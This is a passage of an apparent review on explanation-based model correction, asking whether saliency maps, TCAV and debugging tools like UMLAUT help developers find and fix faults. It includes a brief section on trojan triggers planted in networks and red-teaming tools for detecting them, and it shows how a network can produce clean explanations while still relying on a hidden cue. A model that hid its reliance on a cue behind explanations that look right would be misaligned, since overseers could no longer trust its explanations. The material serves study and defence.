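In the two-feature example, the spurious direction is (0, 1) and $b$ is 0. Subtracting the input's component along that direction turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The model with weights (1, 2) then gives a score of 1, which is right, although its weights haven't changed.

The repair depends on finding the right direction. If the images with the cue also tend to have more of the genuine feature, the classifier might learn (0.6, 0.8) instead. Removing the component along that direction changes the input (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12) and lowers its score from 3 to −0.08, so the model now misclassifies an example it used to get right.

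### A correction on real plant images

The most detailed case on real data involves sugar-beet leaves. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used images of leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs came from healthy plants and others from plants the researchers had infected with a fungus. The images were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A network told healthy from infected discs with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes).

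That seemed too good for such a difficult task, so the researchers examined Grad-CAM maps. For infected leaves, the network responded to the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under healthy and infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant physiologist studied the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues turned her decision into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the gradients at the last convolutional layer. A real expert therefore made the objection once, but they simulated the feedback on individual images.

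The new maps covered only leaf tissue, and on infected leaves they often highlighted the spots. The researchers had no test images without the agar cue, so they replaced the background in the existing images with average values.

| Background of the test images | Balanced accuracy before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
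| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

A drop in accuracy on the original images is expected when a network stops using a useful but misleading cue. On the altered images, the corrected network did better than the original network, which in one case did no better than guessing. The size of the gain depends heavily on which replacement background is used. The artificial backgrounds are also unlike anything in the training images, which may have hurt one network more than the other, so the benefit outside the laboratory is still unknown.

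The researchers could also have blanked out the background of every image before training, since they already had an outline of each leaf. Their main results don't include that comparison.

The correction worked less well elsewhere. With ordinary colour images of the leaves, accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Another test used photographs of five kinds of object, where only the horse photographs contained a source tag. The penalty moved the maps away from the tag, but accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Schramowski and colleagues present this as a success. They may be right, but confirming it would require a test on horse photographs without the tag, and they report accuracy only on the standard ones.

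### How the methods compare

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on the same three datasets. Two had squares deliberately added to the images. The third, ISIC19, contains photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches unrelated to the disease. All feedback came from masks rather than people.

| Method | Digits with squares | Clothing with squares | Skin lesions |
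|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients (RRR, from Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps (RRR-G) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty based on influence functions (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty based on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for highlighting the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
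| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Without planted squares, the same type of network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing, so the best methods completely removed the harm caused by the squares. The reward method had no effect on the clothing. It encourages the network to use the right region but doesn't stop it from also using the square.

None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions, possibly because the images contain other misleading cues. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches, the maps highlighted dark corners in some photographs. They count this as an advantage because the correction revealed a cue they hadn't known about, but it also means that a network can switch from one misleading cue to another.

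They also tested imperfect feedback. With masks that covered only part of each square, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, nearly as much as the 19.9 points from complete masks. Altered copies raised it by only 6.7 points, compared with 20 from complete masks, because each copy still contained the rest of the square. Altered copies also needed many more corrected images than the input-gradient penalty, which worked with a few dozen. Real users, such as those who correct heatmaps in the DeepFuse tool or remove concepts from a model, may make more systematic mistakes than these tests imitate.

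Users usually object to a model that is already trained. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks normally for 50 epochs, until the networks relied on the squares, and then switched on the correction. Four of the six methods restored accuracy, but RBR and CDEP, two of the penalty methods, did not.

### A clean heatmap can hide the same cue

An explanation loss rewards a network for producing a certain explanation. The network can do this by ignoring the cue, but it can also do it while still using the cue.

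In the two-feature example, a deep network, unlike a linear model, could learn the score $x_1 + 2\tanh(10x_2)$ instead of $x_1 + 2x_2$. The new term climbs steeply from −2 to 2 around $x_2 = 0$ and is almost flat elsewhere. For the training input (1, 1), the score is still 3, but the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is practically zero. The explanation penalty is therefore practically zero too, and the total loss is 0.049, as low as for the model that ignores $x_2$. The saliency map would look just as clean. But when $x_2$ becomes −1, the score falls to −1 and the prediction is wrong.

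Grad-CAM has a different limitation. Each cell in the last convolutional layer draws on a wide area of the image, so a cell over the leaf may contain information about the agar beside it, which a penalty on the cells over the agar doesn't remove.

The experiments with planted squares show that networks don't always exploit these gaps, since accuracy recovered when the squares became random. The evidence from the skin lesions is less clear. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly each map highlighted the coloured patches. After they applied a penalty to Grad-CAM maps, the score on those maps fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, but it fell only from 33.2% to 11.9% on input-gradient maps and from 63.6% to 34.7% on LIME maps. A user who checked only Grad-CAM would conclude that the network had almost stopped using the patches. The other maps suggest otherwise, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

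The remaining brightness doesn't prove that the network still used the patches either. On the digits, accuracy recovered completely after the input-gradient penalty, but the square still scored 32.1% in LIME maps. A more reliable check is to change or remove the cue in test images and see whether the predictions change.

A network's explanation maps can also improve while its accuracy falls. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists’ feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) used simulated feedback from masks of medically relevant features. Adding an explanation loss lowered accuracy from 74% to 64%. It raised the overlap between the masks and the network's maps from 0.106 to 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still very low.

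Kadir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method preserves classification performance, because sensitivity, averaged equally over the three types of lesion, stayed at 70%. The network recognised more melanomas (78%, up from 74%) and more benign keratoses (72%, up from 61%), but far fewer ordinary moles (59%, down from 75%). A doctor might accept that trade, since missing a melanoma is usually worse than a false alarm. But a developer could make a similar trade without explanations, by giving melanoma errors more weight in the ordinary loss.

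Kadir and colleagues hope that better maps will increase users' trust, and two questionnaires suggest that maps affect it. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated model learning to classify images of nine black or white squares. Participants knew the correct rule and watched the model's accuracy rise to 100%. Some saw no explanations, some saw dots that came to mark the right squares, and others saw dots that settled on the wrong ones. Correct explanations could raise trust while the model was still making mistakes, and wrong explanations lowered it even when the predictions were right.

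Teso and Kersting had found the same pattern among 17 students. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to show the correct rule and fell to 12% when they did not.

Nobody in either study corrected a model, so the results concern only confidence. The participants' reactions were sensible, because the researchers had designed the dots to match what the model was supposed to have learned. When a model has been trained with an explanation loss, a user can't assume that its explanations match what it learned. If the network has learned to produce a clean map while still using the cue, the map could give the user confidence in a model that hasn't improved.

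### Gains that don't depend on the objection

An explanation loss may also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the user's correction. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with arbitrary masks, which should make no difference. For most methods the effect on the digits was small, but CDEP gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones. Almost all of CDEP's improvement therefore did not depend on the content of the feedback, so they question its reliability. RBR lost 22.1 points with arbitrary masks, so a careless user could greatly reduce a model's accuracy with it.

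Ross and colleagues describe a procedure that needs no masks from a user. The program trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with a penalty for relying on those pixels, and repeats. This produces a series of networks that rely on different features, from which an expert can choose. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched ordinary accuracy. The expert still has to recognise the better network, because some later ones used the squares again.

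Other methods don't involve people. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network, then computes a map for the correct class of every training image using SHAP, which divides the class's score among parts of the image. It then adds a second branch that learns to predict these maps and a new classifier that combines the features from both branches. The loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the squared difference between the predicted maps and the SHAP maps.

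Accuracy rose by 0.24 to 4.72 points in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. MobileNet, for example, improved from 94.63% to 96.27% on CIFAR-10. But the second branch is almost a complete copy of the original network, so the combined model is much larger. Training the same branch without maps, or with shuffled ones, would show how much the explanations contribute. Apicella and colleagues compare their model with the original network and two other explanation-based methods, but not with either of these controls.

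Earlier work by the same group reported a much larger gain. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) used maps to hide the parts of each image that didn't support its correct class, and accuracy on one dataset rose from 66.3% to 97.6%. But making the mask requires the correct label, even for test images, so the mask itself can reveal that label, which explains the large gain. The paper acknowledges that this would be unrealistic for new images and presents the experiment as a test of what ideal explanations could contribute.

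### Fixes that need no explanation

A developer who knows about a misleading cue may not need an explanation to repair the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates detecting such cues from correcting them, and notes that correction requires knowing that the cue is there. A heatmap could therefore help find the fault even if it plays no part in the repair, as with the doctor–nurse classifier.

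One simple repair is to retrain only the last layer on a balanced set of images, in which the cue is equally common in every class. In the two-feature example, a balanced set would contain (1, 1) and (1, −1) with positive labels, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with negative ones. The average loss on this set is 0.681 for weights (1, 2) and 0.049 for weights (3, 0), so ordinary training moves towards the right model. CAIPI's altered copies work in much the same way, by breaking the link between the cue and the label.

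Balanced retraining requires the developer to record only whether each image contains the cue, which is quicker than drawing an outline. It also fits only one layer, which takes far less computation than training a whole network with a penalty on its gradients. Its loss directly measures errors on images where the cue is misleading, so a failure raises the loss even when the heatmap looks clean.

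But the last layer can only reweight the features it receives. If the earlier layers pass on only the sum $x_1 + 2x_2$, no choice of final weights will separate the genuine feature from the spurious one. The developer also needs examples of the rare combinations, such as horses without a tag. The sugar-beet researchers had no infected leaves on healthy-looking agar, so they would have had to grow and photograph new samples or edit their existing photographs.

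This makes explanation losses most attractive when someone can mark the cue but can't obtain balanced data, and much less so when balanced data is available. Friedrich and colleagues compared explanation-based methods only with one another and with an uncorrected network, so their results don't show whether drawing masks is more useful than spending the same time collecting better examples.

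## Can people find a model's faults from its explanations?

People sometimes find a model's faults from its explanations, mostly when they already know what kind of fault to look for. When researchers compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, the benefit was usually small or too uncertain to measure. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had planted the fault.

### Which faults show up in a saliency map

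A saliency map can only reveal a fault that changes the map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether four kinds of fault changed the maps produced by about 15 methods. They scored how alike two maps looked, with 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|---|
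| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Most maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Little: maps for the same image with a right and a wrong label scored 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Reset weights | Replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | Large for some methods, almost none for others |
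| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other subjects | Often little visible change, though most methods ranked the pixels in a nearly unrelated order |

The maps did best on the background. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the cue. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map that marked only the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second target, but that target was easier to match because the researchers built it partly from each method's own output.

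The deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus used when they redesigned AlexNet, is one of the methods that didn't detect the reset weights. They were examining the first two layers, so a method that doesn't reflect the higher layers wouldn't have misled them. But it could easily mislead someone who wanted to know why the network made a particular prediction.

Finding wrong labels may require a different kind of explanation. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects the network's loss on a given input. In a small extra test, Adebayo and colleagues used them to rank the training images from most to least suspect, and found that a developer would have to check 11% of the set on average to find a mislabelled one. They caution that this needs much more testing.

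### What people relied on when they judged a model

The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

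The maps came from gradient saliency or one of two refinements of it:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x S(x+n_i) \qquad \text{IntGrad}(x) = (x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 \nabla_x S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $S$ is the class score and $x$ is the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the photograph (50 in this study), each with different random noise $n_i$ added, which removes some of the scatter. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image $\bar{x}$ to the photograph.

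Participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, a model with a reset top layer, and a sound model shown dog breeds it had never learned. They usually cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the heatmaps. This was sensible, since people who can see that a model is mislabeling dogs don't need a heatmap to reject it.

The fourth faulty model was harder to judge. It had learned to recognise each breed by its background, because every beagle in its training pictures was in a canyon and every Chihuahua was in front of a blue sky. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model's predictions showed little sign of the fault.

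| Average rating | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from saliency maps, but their figures are a little more encouraging. Participants rated the faulty model 1.5 points lower than the sound one with gradient saliency and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad, and most said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated the faulty model slightly higher.

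It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the maps, because every participant saw them. Some people may have become suspicious just from seeing every beagle in a canyon. The researchers point out that people may rely on predictions less when they can't check the labels themselves.

### Faults the user doesn't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group that saw only predictions. They also told some randomly chosen participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Of the 200 participants, about half had trained a model before and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants again rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

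| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, and only after a warning. Among people who had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. The group shown influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their ratings didn't distinguish the two. The SmoothGrad and TCAV groups rated the faulty model below the sound one, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop anyone from releasing it.

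A low rating doesn't show diagnosis either, since someone might give a faulty model a 2 just because the maps look messy.

The researchers' tests without participants help explain why the warning mattered. They trained networks on images of dogs and on X-rays of hands and knees. In some training sets, one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network used this cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty only if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and as sound only if it moved fewer than 10%. This check avoids the problem in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where a network could ignore a planted caption.

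Each kind of explanation could reveal the tag, but only if the user chose an image or concept that involved it. A heatmap highlights the tag if the user picks an image that contains it and asks about the class that goes with it. TCAV gives "hospital tag" a high score if the user thinks to test that concept, but the scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, show nothing unusual. Influence functions return tagged training images if the user starts from a tagged test image.

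Saliency maps can also raise false alarms. The next table compares gradient maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relied on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Network that did not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

A developer who saw the tag highlighted in a map could therefore conclude very little from it. On the dog pictures, the tag stood out slightly more in the maps of the network that didn't use it. TCAV was less prone to this error. Neither method reliably detected the blurred background. Gradient maps scored only 0.13 to 0.29 even for networks that relied on it, and TCAV had trouble detecting it when the researchers tested for it directly.

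A program could propose the concepts to test, so that users don't need to suspect a particular fault first. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a response from later in 2022, is more optimistic, with a subtitle saying that some of these explanations "may be effective" for cues nobody suspects. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect such cues. Such a score can show that the explanations contain information about the fault, but people may still overlook that information, as many did with the dog backgrounds.

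### Choosing the better of two models

Developers often have to choose between models, and researchers can use that choice as a task with a right answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) trained two networks to detect buses and trains. They gave one network correct labels and trained the other with cars, vans and trucks as the positive examples, so it became a car detector.

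The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest at random into seven groups of about six. Each participant studied 32 example images with both networks' predictions, then answered three questions about which network to deploy at a station and 12 about which was more likely to classify a particular image correctly.

In a second task, participants saw how a single network responded to 32 images before and after the researchers blurred a large patch of each. They then predicted whether blurring would change the network's answer for each of 12 new images.

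One group saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions. The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules, without using a network, to reveal the answer. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated which network was right about an image. In the second, the maps gave only a general idea of how the network behaved.

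| Explanations | Choosing the better model | p-value | Predicting the effect of blurring | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | | 56.9% | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 0.074 | 65.3% | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 0.906 | 63.1% | 0.438 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 0.518 | 54.2% | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 0.010 | 63.3% | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 0.875 | 58.3% | 0.867 |
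| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 0.249 | 68.1% | 0.171 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The usual threshold is 0.05, but with six comparisons, at least one p-value is fairly likely to fall below it by chance. Im and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by six and required a p-value below 0.0083. None of the differences met this threshold. The closest was the 48.9% for SmoothGrad throughout, which would have meant that the maps did harm if it had met the threshold.

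This null result doesn't show that saliency maps are useless. Im and colleagues say the sample was too small to detect "very small improvements", but it could easily have missed large ones too. For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, the maps would have had to raise accuracy from 68% to about 88%, and even half that gain would be valuable to a developer.

Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 90 answers from six people as independent, when someone who has misunderstood one of the networks will get many of the questions wrong. The published margins of error are consistent with the same assumption. The added uncertainty also makes the apparent harm from SmoothGrad less convincing, since one participant in a group of six can move the average by as much as 17 points.

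The oracle maps are more informative because it is known how well people could do with them. Anyone who worked out the rule could use the maps to answer all 12 questions about individual images, and would score at least 80%. The group averaged 75.6%, so some participants hadn't worked out the rule. One person who saw the oracle maps with the examples thought a network was looking for "long horizontal smears".

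Participants also described the networks in their own words. About 42% of those with oracle maps mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without explanations and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately therefore applies only to the artificial oracle maps.

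In the blurring task, real maps may have distracted people from an easy pattern. If the network detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, though this is one of several comparisons and the groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy. The comments that Im and colleagues reproduce in full suggest why the gap might occur. Several people with maps wrote about what the network "focuses on", while those without maps tended to write about which images it got wrong.

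### Predicting what a network will do

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict its output on new images, including its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples, then predicted the network's output. They predicted whether it would report a cat for half of the photographs, and whether it would report a horse for the other half. Half of the participants saw a saliency map beside each example. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

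Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). This is the clearest gain from ordinary saliency maps in any of these experiments, but it amounts to less than one additional correct answer per 14 photographs.

Both scores are also less impressive than they look, because a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. It had also reported the animal in nine of the 12 examples, so participants could have worked out from those that "yes" was usually the right answer.

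Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes, which matter most to a developer. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. We can't draw firm conclusions about each kind of mistake, because the study included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

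The maps did change what people noticed. In the groups with maps, 83.9% of the features that participants thought the network used were parts of the animal, such as legs or ears. In the groups without maps, 54.6% were, and participants mentioned the background or the colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to ignore properties of the whole image, such as contrast, because no particular pixels can represent them. The blurred backgrounds in the X-ray experiments were a fault of roughly this kind.

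### Testing a guess on the model

In all the experiments so far, participants could only look at what they were shown, but developers can also change an input and see what happens. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let online workers do this with hotel reviews, which the models classified as genuine or fake. The models were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 60% for people.

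For each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in it. The prediction and the confidence (the probability the model gave to its answer) updated as they typed. The edits could not change the review's opinion of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about a rude receptionist. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that influenced the model's prediction. After every two training reviews, participants saw a test review without highlights.

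One of the models was linear, meaning it added up a fixed weight for each word, so the highlights could show exactly how it worked.

| Linear model | No highlights | Highlighted word weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Training reviews on which participants reversed the prediction | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Test reviews on which participants reversed the prediction | 15.0% | 16.0% |
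| Average fall in the model's confidence, test reviews | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

Participants who had seen the weights could lower the model's confidence further, even after the highlights were removed, but they were no better at guessing its predictions. A study that measured only guesses would have missed this benefit. The effect was much larger while the highlights were visible. Arora and colleagues removed them for the test to measure what people had learned. A developer can keep the explanation on the screen, so the figures for the training reviews may be closer to real use.

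The other model was BERT, a deep language network. Highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients, which explain one review at a time, didn't help people lower BERT's confidence on the test reviews. Participants did become significantly better at manipulating BERT when they saw the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate it, together with a list of the words that counted most overall.

A list of important words applies to every review, so people can use it on a new one and to choose edits to try. In one example, the model associated "My" and "family" with fake reviews, and a participant could test this immediately by deleting the words. Developers do something similar when they look for a spurious cue, but these participants were trying to fool the model, and nobody asked them to say what was wrong with it.

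Arora and colleagues measured how much highlights help people who can test their guesses by editing, which is a useful comparison for developers. The study doesn't show how much the editing contributed, because the control group could edit too. Measuring that would take another group that could look but not edit.

### Developers with a full set of tools

The most encouraging study is also the closest to real debugging. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour to examine a classifier for ten bird species. In the scenario, an intern had built the classifier and left, and the company wanted to know whether it was ready for use.

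The researchers had chosen the training images so that the model would learn to rely on the wrong features. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model learned to use the cactus to identify the bird. Some of these faults caused wrong predictions. Others were hidden because the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

Participants had SmoothGrad maps, a confusion matrix, the images themselves and a page on how experts recognise each species. They could also use words to search for concepts, because crowd workers had described what the saliency maps highlighted and a program had linked those descriptions to the model's predictions. For example, a participant could look up how often the model used "cactus" when it predicted a Gila woodpecker, and how often those predictions were right.

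Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and proposing a relevant correction, and half a point for identifying the fault alone. The average score was 3.5, and the best participants scored 7. Two-thirds of the participants identified faults. Some of those with little experience of computer vision didn't know where to start and found one fault or none. Three very experienced participants, who didn't want to debug by looking at the model's features, also found fewer than two faults. The researchers left these three out of the plotted results.

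These scores don't show what the explanations contributed, because nobody did the task without them. The confusion matrix and the training images might have been enough for an experienced developer to spot the cacti. The researchers also steered the sessions by discussing four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Participants didn't consider that the model might be right for the wrong reason until someone prompted them. This agrees with the experiment on warnings, even though these participants had far better tools. Balayn and colleagues also saw people misread explanations and settle on the wrong fault because it fitted what they already believed.

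### Triggers that ordinary images don't contain

A harder case is a trojan, a fault that someone deliberately trains into a network so that it misbehaves when a certain trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests how well interpretability tools help people discover the triggers of trojans. Its benchmark contains 12 trojans of three types. The researchers compared seven existing methods that synthesise images from scratch, much as feature visualisation does, and added two of their own. They conclude that these methods "do more with less" than saliency maps but still have much room for improvement.

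A saliency map can highlight a trigger only in an image that contains it, and finding such an image is most of the work of finding the fault. A synthesis method needs only the network. It may produce something that resembles the trigger, but a person still has to recognise it, which can be as hard as interpreting any other feature visualisation. Trojans may also be easier to synthesise than natural faults, because an attacker trains the network to respond strongly to the trigger.

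### Why some faults are easier to find

The best evidence is for knowing what to look for, because Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned which participants were warned. A warning wasn't enough, either alone or with heatmaps. Warned participants who saw only predictions still rated the faulty model 4. Participants rejected the model only when they had both a warning and a score for the cue, identified by name.

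The explanations worked best when the developer already suspected the fault, which limits the value of the finding. A developer who suspects a hospital tag has less need of an explanation, because they can cover the tag and check the predictions. This also avoids the false alarms that saliency maps produce.

Faults are also easier to find when they are visible in a single image. A tag or a background, for example, can stand out in one heatmap. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the model less after they saw the explanations, which fits this pattern, although there was no separate control group. Wrong labels, blur and a network that detects cars instead of buses are harder to see in one heatmap, and a developer may find them only by comparing many images. In Balayn and colleagues'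 study, the fault that participants had the most trouble with had produced a single error, a lesser goldfinch classified as a hairy woodpecker. Only two participants suggested a plausible cause, and the others said they needed more examples to compare.

The case for letting people test their guesses is plausible but weaker. The two studies that allowed some form of testing had some of the best results, but they also differed from the others in the task, the participants and the kind of explanation. Both also gave people summaries of the whole model, such as a list of important words or the share of predictions that involved a cactus, and these may have helped more than the testing did. To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary testing and summaries independently and include a group with neither.

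Planted faults may also differ from the ones developers encounter in practice. They are usually strong, consistent and few, and participants in an experiment may guess that something is wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current test designs might not transfer to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. This would make studies easier to compare, but the collection would contain only faults that somebody had thought of in advance, and people had the most trouble with faults they didn't suspect.

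## Do developers follow a tool's suggested changes, and do the changes work?

Developers fix more faults when a tool tells them what is wrong and what to change, if the tool recognises the fault. In the most convincing study, they fixed an average of 2.5 of 3 planted bugs with the tool and 1.5 without it. There is much less evidence about what developers do when the advice is wrong, and the studies don't report how well the repaired models performed.

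These tools mostly explain why a network trains badly, whereas a saliency map explains a single prediction. They also suggest a diagnosis or a change, which many developers say they want. Tools such as DeepFuse instead rely on the user to supply the correction.

### From an expert's rule to a line of code

Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) describe UMLAUT, a tool for people who know some machine learning but aren't experts. The user adds three lines to a program written with Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. UMLAUT then applies ten rules from textbooks, lecture notes and practitioners' blogs. Some rules check the network's structure before training, and others check the data and the training curves after each epoch.

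One structural rule checks for consecutive linear layers with no activation function, such as ReLU, between them. A single layer could replace them, as with the nearly linear layers in the CNNVis study.

A rule for overfitting uses the curves. If $L_t$ is the training loss after epoch $t$ and $V_t$ is the validation loss, UMLAUT issues a warning when

$$V_t - V_{t-1} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad L_t - L_{t-1} \le 0$$

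This check compares only two epochs, so it can raise false alarms. Suppose the training loss falls steadily while the validation loss goes from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.91 and 0.86. The warning appears at 0.91, even though the validation loss is still falling overall. A timeline of warnings helps the user see whether this warning was a one-off or part of a pattern.

Each warning leads the user from a symptom to a possible repair. If a developer forgets to rescale the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, the warning contains:

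1. a title with a severity level, in this case the lowest of three;
2. a short explanation that inputs should normally lie between −1 and 1;
3. the value that triggered the rule, such as a maximum of 255, and the epoch in which it occurred;
4. a line of code that divides the pixel values by 128 and subtracts 1, so that 0 becomes −1 and 255 becomes about 0.99;
5. links to documentation, to a search of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and to the relevant place in the user's own program.

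Clicking on a warning also highlights the relevant epochs on the loss and accuracy curves. The overfitting warning has no link to the user's code. It suggests either making layers smaller or adding dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. The rule can't determine which remedy would work better.

### Fifteen participants and six planted bugs

Schoop and colleagues tested UMLAUT with 15 people, 14 of them graduate students. Each participant debugged two short programs that trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one with UMLAUT and one without. They had 15 minutes per program and could search the web in both conditions. The researchers varied which program came first and which one participants debugged with UMLAUT.

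Each program contained three bugs, none of which caused an error message.

| Program | Planted bug | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | No softmax, the step that turns the network's scores into probabilities | Severe: no better than chance |
| A | A dropout rate of 0.8, which switches off most of the neurons | About 6–20% |
| A | Pixel values not rescaled | Up to about 5% |
| B | A learning rate (the size of each training step) of −1,000 instead of 0.001 | Severe: no better than chance |
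| B | No ReLU between layers | About 6–20% |
| B | Validation images that were also in the training set | Up to about 5% |

Participants found an average of 2.8 bugs with UMLAUT and 1.8 without it. They fixed an average of 2.5 with it and 1.5 without it, or roughly 38 and 23 of 45 bugs across all participants. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004 for each).

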